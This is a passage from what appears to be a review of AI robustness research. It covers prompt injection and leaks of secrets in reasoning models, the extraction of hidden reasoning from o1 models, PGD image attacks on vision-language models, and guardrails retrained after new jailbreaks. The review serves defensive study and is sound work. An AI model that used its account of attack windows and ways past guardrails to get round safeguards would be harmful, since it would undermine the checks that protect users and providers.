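The same arithmetic favours an attacker who resubmits an input to a random classifier. With a per-token leak probability of p = 0.0001, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but extending a chain of reasoning can't remove a leak that has already occurred.

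How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is lost as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as usable there as in the final answer. But an injection usually aims to change what the model does in the end. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the steepest decline they found, which was for injections, is therefore the least worrying in practice.

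Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Some models call external tools while they reason, so an injected instruction can do damage before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of this, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. In a public competition, people also extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini, at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

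The gains with hidden reasoning also deserve caution. Wu and colleagues measured them on fixed datasets of attacks, and say they used none designed specifically for reasoning models.

### Robust models gain more from extra computation

Longer reasoning helped less against image attacks than on the arithmetic tasks. On a set of images perturbed to fool other models, a version of o1 that accepts images made errors 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model benefits from extra computation only if its training has covered something close to the attacked input, because otherwise it can't perceive the input well enough to reason about it.

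They tested this with three related models that answer questions about images and differ in how much adversarial training they received. PGD perturbed a picture of an object to make the model give a particular wrong answer about its shape, colour or texture. The prompt described the object correctly and told the model to trust that description over the image. Repeating the description was a crude way to add computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, at a large ℓ∞ budget of 64/255.

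| Adversarial training | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extensively trained model gained by far the most. The lightly trained model also gained noticeably, from 18.8 steps to 27.2, with a smaller budget of 16/255, which was closer to what its training had covered.

However, these figures measure how much computation an attack takes, not whether one exists, and 63 gradient steps take little. The budget also allows changes large enough to make it unclear what counts as a successful attack. When the attacker wanted the extensively trained model to call a football a cube, PGD visibly reshaped the ball into a cube, which makes the model's wrong answer less of a mistake.

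A second experiment used written reasoning and the transferred images from the o1 test. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the reasoning added. The two large models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30.

| Model | Adversarial training | Gain, clean images | Gain, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 9.5 | 9.5 |
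| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 10.5 | 5.0 |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the adversarially trained models had statistically significant gains on attacked images. That alone is weak evidence, because with 200 images, gains of 6.5 and 11.0 points differ by only nine images. The comparison with clean images is more convincing, because all three models without adversarial training lost around half or more of their gain under attack, while the two adversarially trained models lost none.

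They also tested a model trained specifically for long reasoning. Thousands of tokens of reasoning per image made it significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

If the hypothesis is right, test-time reasoning adds to training-time robustness but can't replace it. All the evidence comes from attacks on images, though. For text, nobody has a well-defined set of perturbations to train on, and the defences that trained on known attacks did badly against the attacks Nasr and colleagues used.

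### Updating a safeguard after an attack

A model's parameters stay the same however long it reasons, so an attack prompt that works today will probably keep working. A provider can change that by retraining a guardrail, a separate and usually much smaller model that screens prompts or answers.

Guardrails go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and found that it became less accurate over the following nine months. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing guardrail, LlamaGuard-8B, on three methods of disguising a request. The guardrail caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the requests disguised by each method, respectively.

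Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a guardrail can learn from very few examples. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. Another language model then generated up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the defender trained the guardrail on these and harmless prompts.

This cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three protected models. For variants the defender hadn't seen, the factor was more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the generated examples, the two kinds of attack together still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with all of them.

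These reductions are impressive, but they were measured on variants from test sets prepared in advance, not against an attacker working on the updated guardrail. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds may find ways to exploit it. Each version of the guardrail is a fixed target until the next update, like an image model that is retrained between releases.

The most detailed account of such updates in practice comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Their system maintains the guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, and responds both to new jailbreak techniques and to new kinds of harmful content. A security team first confirms each threat and supplies at least 30 examples. The system then does the following:

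1. It generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new kind of harmful content, the harmless ones cover the same topic, so the guardrail can't simply learn to block the topic.
2. It checks the labels and tests the current guardrail on the examples, then adjusts the mix to concentrate on the direction in which the guardrail errs.
3. It retrains the guardrail, diagnoses any remaining weakness and decides whether to train further or release the new version.

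An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. That figure mainly measures automation, and it comes from a team that includes the company's own staff. Attackers could still adapt a threat that the system has "closed" to get past the new version.

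Other systems need even less human input. *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes regularly retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels, and reports that errors didn't build up because jailbreaks changed slowly enough. This is reassuring about natural drift but not about deliberate poisoning, which badly damaged some of the image classifiers that adapted to live inputs. Having people confirm each threat, as Sangfor does, gives some protection against poisoning.

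*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates itself using internal feedback and outside sources. It searches periodically, such as weekly or monthly, for newly published jailbreak datasets and research, and adds them to databases that the guardrail consults. This can prepare it for attacks that its own users haven't tried yet, provided someone has published them.

All these methods leave a period in which a new attack works. Peng and colleagues argue that this is tolerable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to achieve anything serious. It isn't tolerable when a single answer could do great damage, because the attacker will already have that answer by the time the provider updates the guardrail.
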